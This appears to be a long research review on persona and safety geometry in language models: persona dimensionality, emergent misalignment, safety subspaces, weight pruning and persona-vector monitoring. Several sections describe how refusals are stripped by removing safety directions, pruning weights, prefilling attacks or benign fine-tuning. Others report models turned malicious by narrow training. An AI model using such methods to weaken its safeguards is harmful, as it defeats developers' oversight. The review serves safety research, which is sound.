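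Part of the axis's prominence may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. A role with two vectors, one of them from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, adds a contrast along this axis. However, a second analysis that used 240 traits instead of roles also produced a low-dimensional space. Its main component ran from traits like "methodical" to traits like "flippant".

The 70% threshold could also leave out important traits. A tendency to mislead auditors, for example, would barely affect the answers to 240 general questions, so it would contribute almost no variance.

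Lu and colleagues then applied the persona components to 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, where the components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Some of the variance the components explain may reflect content too. For example, Gemma's second component separates informal roles from systematic ones, and activations could easily move along it when the subject changes from a recipe to a tax form.

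Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Other researchers have counted personality traits and personas in different ways, and their counts vary widely.

### How the sample affects the count

Some studies find few dimensions largely because they sample few vectors. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed one direction for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Three principal components explained 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions in the four models they list. They conclude that personality occupies a shared low-dimensional subspace.

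Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average vector, after which the five vectors add up to zero:

$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5 = 0$$

Subtracting the mean from the five trait vectors makes them sum to zero, so they span at most four dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly across those four, three components would explain 75% of it, compared with 60% without the subtraction. The reported percentage is higher than 75%, so the traits do overlap somewhat, but most of that percentage follows from using only five vectors and subtracting their mean. Five vectors also can't reveal a sixth dimension of personality.

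*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 385 trait scales, such as cold to warm, from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played characters from both ends of each scale, and the difference between its average activations at the two ends gave a direction for the trait. The first component explained 37% of the variance among these directions, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%.

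The table compares these results with what an even spread of variance would give:

| Sample | Result | With an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 377 to 463 role vectors (Lu and colleagues) | 4 to 19 components explain 70% | 264 to 324 components would explain 70% |
| 385 trait directions (Geng and colleagues) | 2 components explain 59% | 2 components would explain 0.5% |
| 5 trait directions (Bhandari and colleagues) | 3 components explain 93 to 96% | 3 components would explain 75% |

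The sample sizes therefore don't explain the low counts for roles or for the 385 traits. The choice of traits still matters, because a list with forty words for kindness will produce a strong kindness component in almost any model. About a fifth of the trait pairs that Geng and colleagues compared belonged to clusters of near-synonyms.

Of the two main components, one concerns intellectual competence and the other social warmth, which are also the two main dimensions psychologists have found in people's impressions of one another. Similarities among the model's trait directions had a correlation of 0.77 with similarities in the volunteers' ratings, and 0.71 after the researchers excluded pairs of near-synonyms. They tested only one model and did not check whether these components affect its behavior.

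Counting principal components can also overestimate the number of dimensions, because principal component analysis fits only flat spaces. One number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on a coiled spring, but the analysis needs three dimensions to describe the coil.

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) estimated the dimension of persona space while allowing for such curves. They gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and obtained estimates between 15 and 23 from the models' activations. One of their two methods measures how quickly a persona's number of neighbors grows with the search radius. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies that number by about $2^d$. Keeping 99% of the variance in the same activations took 200 to 500 flat components, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on the counting method.

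The lower figure is uncertain. When $d$ is 20, doubling the radius should multiply the number of neighbors by about a million, and 2,000 personas can show that growth only over a very narrow range of distances. Xu and colleagues did find that curvature helps predict behavior. In Llama, distance along the curved surface correctly identified which of two personas behaved more like a third persona in 68.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing.

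### Counting skills in the same way

A low number of persona dimensions supports the strong claim only if skills have more dimensions. Researchers have also applied principal component analysis to skills and found even fewer.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They proposed that each model $m$ has a short list of capabilities $S_m$, and that its result on benchmark $i$ is a weighted sum of them:

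$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i \cdot S_m$$

Three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third emphasized mainly programming. With fewer than ten benchmarks, the top three components would explain at least a third of the variance in any dataset, but 97% is far more.

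*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the method defines a model's capabilities as its first three components. The number of capabilities is therefore partly the researchers' choice, but a useful one, because these components predicted performance on more complex tasks better than model size or training compute did.

The pattern also holds for recent models and many more benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores. A two-factor method also predicted held-out scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

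Small factors would be hard to find in the capability data because public sources provided only 23.3% of the possible scores, and different testing software can change a score by more than 5 points. Even so, if 19 components prove that personality is low-dimensional, then skill, with two components, presumably has even fewer dimensions.

That conclusion would be wrong, because these studies measure variation among models, while the persona studies measure variation within one model. Suppose every model has separate mechanisms for history, algebra and French, and more training improves all three. Models with more training will then score higher in every subject, so one factor will explain nearly all the differences between models, even though each model contains three unrelated mechanisms. A skill that every model has mastered equally would add nothing to the number of factors, however complicated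 the skill is.

Training seems to account for much of the main factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of similarly trained models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

There are two ways to make the comparison fairer. One is to give personality tests to the same 84 models and count the factors in their answers. The other is to have one model perform several hundred tasks, average its activations for each task and count the components among the averages. No published study appears to have compared traits and skills either way.

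A comparison of traits and skills inside one model would be hard to design. Lu and colleagues could ask the ghost and consultant personas the same questions, which removed most of the variation in subject matter. Translating a text and writing a proof require different questions, so vectors for skills would also contain differences in subject and format. Those differences would probably raise the number of dimensions counted for skills, even if the mechanisms behind skills were no more complex than those behind traits.

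### Why traits might come in groups

The usual explanation for a low-dimensional persona space is that people's traits are correlated, so one fact about a writer helps a model predict others. Africa and Irving share this view.

In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic developed this idea into the persona selection model. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, pre-training teaches a model to infer which character would have written a text and continue it as that character. Post-training shifts the model strongly toward one character, the helpful assistant, without erasing the others.

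One way to understand this is as a Bayesian update. If $c$ is a character and $D$ is the training data, then

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(D \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer would write code with a security flaw half the time, while a well-meaning one would do so by accident 5% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the probability rises to about 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. A malicious programmer would probably also give bad medical advice, so training on this code changes the model's answers to medical questions. But if the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class, both kinds of programmer would write it, and the probability should stay at 1%.

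This explains why a small amount of training could change many traits together, but the same reasoning applies to skills. People who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry, and Geng and colleagues found that intellectual competence was the strongest component among the traits they studied. A model may therefore select how competent to appear much as it selects how kind to be. Selecting a brilliant character would only elicit skills the model already has, but this explanation still gives no reason to think traits are simpler than skills.

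Some evidence suggests that persona space forms in pre-training. When Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma read answers that the assistant version had written in character, its main components were almost identical to the assistant version's. Both versions read the same text, though, so some of the agreement comes from differences in wording that any good language model would represent.

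### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found what may be the clearest case of narrow training changing a model's whole persona. After they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. This broad change, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

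The persona selection model predicts both results, but training doesn't behave exactly like the update above. If every example multiplied the odds of malice by ten, 6,000 examples would make malice almost certain. But Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a broader set.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the relevant character inside a model before any such training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each of a set of answers twice, once with a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a description of the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description.

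Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas, including code and sports, and kept the four strongest directions in each. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. On average, 51% of the subspace for one area lay within the subspace for another, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces of the same size. About 82% of the persona subspace shared across areas lay outside the subspace for writing style.

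Nadaf then intervened on the subspace at three layers. One experiment removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Another added it to the original model, which had received no such training:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same training, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
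| No bad training, with the persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |

Adding more of the vector raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment.

These are strong effects for so few directions, but Nadaf chose to keep four, so the result doesn't show that four is the minimum. The subspace also fails the harder part of the definition of steering dimensionality used for refusal, which requires that removing the subspace eliminate the behavior. Removing it from a model that had already learned to misbehave eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. As with sycophancy, adding a few directions could produce the behavior, but much of it remained without them.

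Constraining or editing the weights was even less effective. When Nadaf prevented two groups of weight matrices from changing along the persona subspace during fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also left the disposition in place. One subtracted the persona component of the weight update, which was only 0.3% of the total change. Another cleared the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but adding the persona vector to the activations brought the misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit.

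So a disposition can depend on a low-dimensional subspace in the activations and still be hard to find in the weights. But all three edits used the same translation of activation directions into weights, and that translation overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance, so edits based on a better translation might succeed.

The most serious limitation is that the successful intervention, training with the subspace removed, prevented both the broad misalignment and the bad advice the model was being trained to give. The model's score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf calculated this score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two were bound to move together to some extent. Still, the intervention may have left the model unable to portray any bad character, which would be a loss of ability as much as a change in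 disposition.

Some of Nadaf's other results fit the persona selection model less well. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on the same code presented as educational. But a step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed it further still. After full training, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for insecure code. In this model, presenting the code as educational did not protect against misalignment as it had for Betley and colleagues.

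All the experiments used one post-trained model, so they don't establish whether the subspace formed in pre-training. Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open models.

### Changing a character without losing knowledge

If character and knowledge are separate, training should be able to change one without changing the other. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on answers that a stronger model had written in an openly malicious character. The questions covered everyday subjects such as health and car maintenance. The trained models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, barely changed.

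Training on incorrect advice, by contrast, lowered MMLU scores across subject areas and produced almost no misalignment. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intention to harm or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical, so a model that was merely careless would not have counted. This strict definition may be one reason bad advice had so much less effect here than in Nadaf's experiments, which included the same 14-billion-parameter model.

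These results support the distinction between dispositions and capabilities, since the malicious models could still answer the test questions when set to do so. They provide little evidence about dimension, because a complicated change could also leave MMLU scores intact, and Su and colleagues did not restrict the size of the update to find the smallest one that works. They also did not test the reverse, whether a model's character stays the same when it is taught a new skill.

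Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that harmful training may do more than select a different character. They gave 1,000 persona descriptions to Qwen3-235B before and after training it on insecure code, and used the participation ratio to measure how many effective dimensions the resulting activations spanned. At the last layer, the personas spanned 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after training. The drop was about 7 percentage points smaller in a model trained on secure code.

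The participation ratio depends only on the differences between personas, so it would not have changed if training had moved every persona the same distance toward villainy. Costa and Vicente therefore think the model also became worse at telling characters apart. The evidence from activations is weak because it comes from one training run per condition, and the difference from the secure-code model nearly disappears when averaged over all 94 layers.

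The behavioral evidence is stronger. GPT-4o answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. It chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Three other models also shifted toward extreme answers. Their answers also became less consistent, and the same persona often gave different ratings when asked the same question again.

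None of the four models had a detectable drop in MMLU accuracy, although the test used only 228 questions and could have missed a small drop. MMLU also doesn't test the skill of playing a hundred different people convincingly.

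## Can safety be separated from skill in the weights?

Training can make a model malicious with little loss of knowledge, so character and skill seem at least partly separate. But separability neither follows from low dimension nor requires it. Suppose a model also uses its single refusal direction to keep track of a user's instructions. Removing that direction would make the model worse at following instructions. Another trait might need fifty directions that no skill uses, so a researcher could remove all fifty without making the model less skilled.

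Much of the evidence that safety is low-dimensional does not show whether it overlaps with skill in the weights. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the weight changes needed to correct unsafe behavior lie in a low-rank subspace, and that a single refusal example gives nearly the same update direction as a whole batch. Mathematical skill could still depend on the same directions.

### Safety-critical weights

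In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama 2 7B Chat that matter most when it refuses harmful requests. Removing just the top safety direction out of 4,096 from each weight matrix lowered the model's average score on six ordinary language tests from 58% to 38%.

They then protected the 96 directions in each matrix that mattered most for ordinary tasks by removing only the part of the top six safety directions that was perpendicular to those 96. After this, 71% of the model's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrases, and its average score stayed at 58%. In a similar procedure for individual weights, removing less than 3% of them was enough to disable the model's safeguards.

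Other weights could also affect safety. Fine-tuning the model on 50 ordinary instructions made it comply with 91% of harmful requests. Freezing the most safety-relevant 67% of the weights during this training lowered compliance only to 85%.

### Projecting updates onto an alignment subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether alignment training leaves behind a subspace that belongs to safety alone. Their main experiment had four steps:

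1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$.
2. Find the $k$ strongest singular directions of this update in each matrix, $U_k$, and use them to build a projection $P = U_k U_k^\top$.
3. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers. Each run gives a new update, $\Delta_T$.
4. Keep only the part of the new update that lies in the alignment subspace, so the weights become $W_A + P\Delta_T$.

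If the subspace were specific to safety, it should preserve the effects of harmful training much better than those of mathematics training. The table shows results for a subspace with half the possible directions. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K after mathematics training. Harmfulness is an AI judge's average rating, from 1 to 5, after harmful training.

| Model | Measure | Before | Random half | Top half | Full update |
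|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 47 | 53 | 55 | 61 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 61 | 64 | 65 | 72 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 74 | 75 | 76 | 81 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy | 13 | 22 | 25 | 36 |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | 20 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
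| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

In all five models, the top half of the alignment directions preserved more of both effects than a random half did. The random subspaces retained about as much of each update's squared size, so the same amount of change has more effect along the top directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive in general to changes along these directions.

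The symmetry is imperfect, though. Averaged over the five models, the top half of the directions preserved 47% of the gain in math accuracy and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 35% and 30% for a random half. Choosing the top directions over random ones therefore helped harmful training about twice as much as it helped math training. This difference could be noise, since some of the accuracy gains are only a few points.

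Half of all directions is also a very large subspace. With the top 1% of directions (about 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide), Llama 2 7B scored 21% for accuracy and 1.81 for harmfulness, almost the same as before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subspaces as small as the single direction that controls refusal.

Next, the researchers tried to filter out harm. They trained Llama 2 7B on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, which raised its accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. They then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment subspace, which lowered accuracy and harmfulness together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and harmfulness fell at a similar rate either way, so this test gave no evidence that the top directions are specific to harm.

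Some other subspace might still belong to safety, so they also compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimensions $k_A$ and $k_B$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)}$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite directions, so if they shared a safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. The largest overlap was instead between harmful training and mathematics training, but those two updates started from the same aligned weights, which may explain some of their similarity.

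A more serious problem is that alignment training teaches much more than safety. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21% in the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B to 47% in the aligned version, so we would expect the alignment subspace to be useful for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning two base models only on safe answers, and got similar results. But this training was weak, reducing Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scores 1.74. Training a small Llama model on pairs of better and worse answers about safety also gave results consistent with the main ones.

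The activations for harmful prompts and mathematics prompts also shared many of their main directions. Activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for the mathematics prompts. These findings are consistent with the results on steering refusal, because a direction can control refusal without accounting for much of the variance in the activations. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist but dispute the stronger assumption that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without affecting skills.

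### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights instead of directions. They removed a model's refusals, collected its answers to harmful requests, and gave every weight a score:

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability. A negative score means setting the weight to zero should make that answer less likely. The researchers took the weights with the most negative scores, discarded any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

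To check that pruning did more than restore refusals, the researchers tested the models under attacks that bypass refusal. In one such attack, called prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and the model continues it. On requests similar to those used to find the weights, pruning reduced harmfulness under this attack by 92 to 96% in three models, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five points.

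A harder test combined prefilling with the removal of refusals and used requests from a different dataset. Pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B scored 0.13 and 0.46 after pruning. So pruning weakened the ability to give harmful answers but did not eliminate it in every model.

Pruning weights identified from one type of harm usually affected other types too. For example, pruning the weights for writing malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

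Pruning reduced other skills only slightly on most benchmarks, with the largest drop in following instructions. But it had a larger effect on how the models handled harmless questions close to forbidden subjects. Llama refused 2.3% of ordinary questions about financial advice before pruning and 70.1% afterward. The Qwen models mostly still answered, though the 14-billion-parameter version apologized first in 73% of cases. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate how well safety separates from skill.

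### The same method applied to facts

Orgad and colleagues then tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way. They scored the weights using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions, again excluded those important for ordinary instructions, and pruned different numbers of the rest. However many they pruned, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers fell together, roughly in proportion, in all three models.

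This is one of the few experiments to apply the same method to both a safety-related behavior and an ordinary capability. The result appears to support a real difference between them, but there are at least three reasons to be cautious.

First, the harmfulness score is higher for answers with specific, relevant information. A model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry can't give useful instructions for making a poison, so losing facts should lower the score even if the two mechanisms are separate. Mathematics or grammar would have been a better comparison.

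Second, following ordinary instructions often requires factual knowledge. By protecting the weights important for those instructions, the method may have protected many of the weights that store facts.

Third, producing a harmful answer once the model no longer refuses is arguably a capability, since it concerns what the model can do when directed to. Refusal is more clearly a disposition. The experiment may therefore show that one capability is easier to separate than another. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harmfulness is the only thing their method can isolate.

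They also compared refusal with harmful answering. Pruning refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of each model, removed refusals as effectively as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful answers, no range of layers shorter than half the model was enough, and in the two Qwen models even half wasn't. This fits the idea that a disposition is controlled from a small part of the model while an ability is spread out. However, the refusal weights came from Wei and colleagues' method, which prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as Orgad and colleagues' own method for refusal, so the comparison was far from equal.

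### Alignment training increases separability

The separation was much weaker in models without alignment training. Orgad and colleagues measured the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while losing at most five points of trivia accuracy. Under prefilling it was 47.5% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 92.2% for the aligned version. OLMo 3 7B has public checkpoints from each stage of training, which show the change more gradually:

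| Checkpoint | Prefilling | Prefilling with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | Not tested |
| After training on long texts | 70% | Not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| After preference training | 98% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked largely by making the model refuse more. When the model couldn't refuse, pruning greatly reduced harmful answers only after preference training, which teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones. The training stages differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that preference training caused the change. In the Qwen models, separability also increased with size and was absent at 1.5 billion parameters.

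Pruning left much of the underlying knowledge in place. Llama could still explain why a request was harmful, and its average rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, though some had the form of instructions but no usable content. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model everything it needs to know about malware or poisons. Pruning therefore seems to have mostly removed the model's access to its knowledge, so the loss looks more like a change in what is easy to elicit than a missing capability.

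In a related experiment on emergent misalignment, the researchers pruned the models before fine-tuning them on narrow bad advice. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as well as unpruned models did, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Pruning separated the two behaviors more cleanly than removing the persona subspace during training, which also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

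### Mathematics can be separable too

Factual knowledge may be an unusually hard skill to isolate. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to find weights specific to mathematics in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives, then kept the highest-scoring weights for mathematics problems, except those that also scored highly for reading comprehension or general knowledge.

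In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 1.5 to 1.8% of the parameters. Setting them to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems, but hurt reading and general knowledge about as much as random pruning did. It also lowered scores on three mathematics tests that the researchers had not used to choose the weights, while five other tests of language and reasoning were mostly unaffected.

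This result is a counterexample to the idea that traits are separable and skills are not. The share of weights was at least 1,500 times larger for mathematics than for harmful answers, but that may not mean mathematics is more spread out. Christ and colleagues used a different score and a much smaller model, and they chose the share that gave the best results instead of looking for the smallest one that worked.

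There is better evidence that arithmetic has many parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks implement simple rules, and found no sign of a single procedure like column-by-column subtraction. One neuron, for example, activates when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Many such rules make 158 more likely, and together they make it the model's answer.

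In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for accurate arithmetic. That comes to 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Of these, 91% matched at least one simple rule. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so even addition and division are partly separate skills.

Each of these neurons writes its own vector to the residual stream, so the computation could involve many directions. Deciding whether a request is harmful might also take thousands of small rules, but no study discussed here has counted them. Comparing the 3,200 arithmetic neurons with the single refusal direction would therefore be unfair.

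### Large changes and important weights

Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment training had changed the weights along them. Orgad and colleagues ranked weights by their effect on harmful answers and excluded the ones that ordinary tasks need. Because the two groups looked for different things, their seemingly opposite conclusions may not conflict.

Both results could be true of the same matrix. Suppose alignment training changes it by ten units along a direction that every task uses, and by one unit along a perpendicular direction that only refusal uses. The shared direction accounts for about 99% (100/101) of the squared change, so safety and skill will look entangled to researchers who keep the strongest direction. Researchers who instead look for effects on refusal, and exclude anything useful for other tasks, will find the refusal direction and conclude that safety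 is separable from skill.

Wei and colleagues' experiments support this explanation because they produced both results in one model. Accuracy fell by 20 points when they removed the top safety direction, but barely changed when they protected the useful directions before removing safety directions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) similarly argues that safety directions are hard to isolate in ordinary activations but become separable after a sparse autoencoder decomposes the activations into features.

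The exclusion step also limits what we can conclude from the pruning results. It isolates the separable part of a behavior, if there is one, and leaves out the part that overlaps with other skills. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights can't produce language at all.

Changing a small number of weights can still change a model along many dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 attention and feed-forward matrices, so pruning 40,000 to 80,000 weights removes an average of about 180 to 360 from each. If no two pruned weights in the same matrix share a row or column, the change to each matrix has an average rank of about 180 to 360. By contrast, rank-1 safety training can change every weight in a matrix, but only along a single direction.

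## What low dimension would mean for the robustness of alignment

If a few directions control whether a model refuses or flatters, developers should be able to set those traits easily and monitor them closely. Anyone else with access to the weights could change the traits just as easily. Some of this is true in practice, but low dimension alone doesn't guarantee any of it.

### Easy to instill and easy to undo

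Training a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. Afterward, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points when it answered without reasoning first. These figures are rough because the test had only 35 requests and could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more.

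Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report larger effects. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Guo and colleagues blame low dimension, and they are among the few researchers to have measured a trait and a skill in the same way. For each example $i$, they computed the gradient $g_i$, which describes how changing the weights would affect the probability of the right output. The right output was a refusal for harmful requests and the correct answer for science questions. They then averaged the gradients into a matrix for each part of the network:

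$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how sensitive the output is to weight changes in different directions. In a model without safety training, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. By another estimate, refusals had 8 significant directions and science answers had 11.

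This weakly supports the strong claim that traits need fewer dimensions than skills, since the gap between 8 and 11 is small. Refusals also tend to use similar wording whatever the request, while science answers differ from question to question. Similar target texts produce similar gradients, so the matrix for refusals might be concentrated in a few directions even if deciding when to refuse were complicated.

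Low dimension also doesn't explain why harmless training does so much damage. Suppose refusal depends on one direction out of 4,096. On average, a random change to the activations will have 1/4,096 of its squared length along that direction, or about 1/64 of its length. If refusal depended on 100 directions, their share of the squared length would be 100 times as large. Accidental changes should therefore have little effect on a one-dimensional trait, even though it should be easy to change deliberately.

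So ordinary fine-tuning is probably not random with respect to refusal. One likely reason is that harmless training data contains thousands of examples of compliance and none of refusal. Harmless examples also give a model practice at answering questions, which may explain why skills survived better in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

Guo and colleagues offer another explanation. After the harmless training, sensitivity in the last layer's feed-forward block rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers, and they think this made refusal fragile. However, the gradients used to measure sensitivity also tend to grow when a model gives the target text a low probability, so the higher sensitivity could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

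Refusal was also easy to restore. A few safety examples were enough, and beginning each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing any weights. The model apparently could still detect harmful requests but no longer used that information. Similarly, a few examples largely restored harmful answers after pruning. By contrast, every attempt to remove emergent misalignment by editing the weights failed, although adding a few directions to the activations could produce it. How hard a change is to undo seems to depend more on what remains in the model than on how many directions control the behavior.

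Knowing the relevant directions may help developers protect them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a way to keep the geometry of refusal stable during fine-tuning. Stronger protection preserved more refusals, but too much began to hurt performance on the new task. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA also reduced the early damage, though less so as the training data grew.

### Monitoring traits with persona vectors

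A developer can track ten directions far more easily than billions of weights. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduces an automated way to find such directions. The developer supplies a trait's name and description, and the system generates prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The persona vector is the usual difference in average activations between the two sets of prompts. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

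The projection of the model's activations onto a persona vector, measured before the response began, predicted how the model would behave. Researchers can also measure this projection repeatedly during a conversation or training run to detect a shift toward the trait that the vector represents.

Researchers can even use persona vectors to find problematic data before training starts. Anthropic estimated from the activations how much each example in a large collection of real conversations would strengthen a trait. Models trained on the examples with the highest estimates showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples. The difference remained after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were not obviously bad, such as answers to vague questions, which made models hallucinate more.

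Anthropic also tried to stop bad training data from changing a model's character. Training on a dataset of only wrong answers to mathematics problems made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Steering against the persona vector after training reversed these changes but lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test. Adding the same vector during training and removing it afterward limited the changes with little or no loss on MMLU.

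Researchers can add the evil vector during training to keep a model from learning the trait. Suppose the model could fit the bad examples by raising its projection onto the vector from 2 to 5. If researchers add 3 during training, the weights don't have to change to produce that increase. When they stop adding the vector, the projection returns to 2. This should work well if the examples change the trait mainly along that vector, and less well if they also change it in other ways. MMLU is a narrow measure of skill, so the method could have harmful side effects that it would miss.

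### Drift that tests can miss

Kaplan's instrument measures changes in behavior and compares them with readings from the activations. The main test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would decline resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another model classifies the answers. Each tested model answers the full set twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The smallest change the test can reliably detect is about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama.

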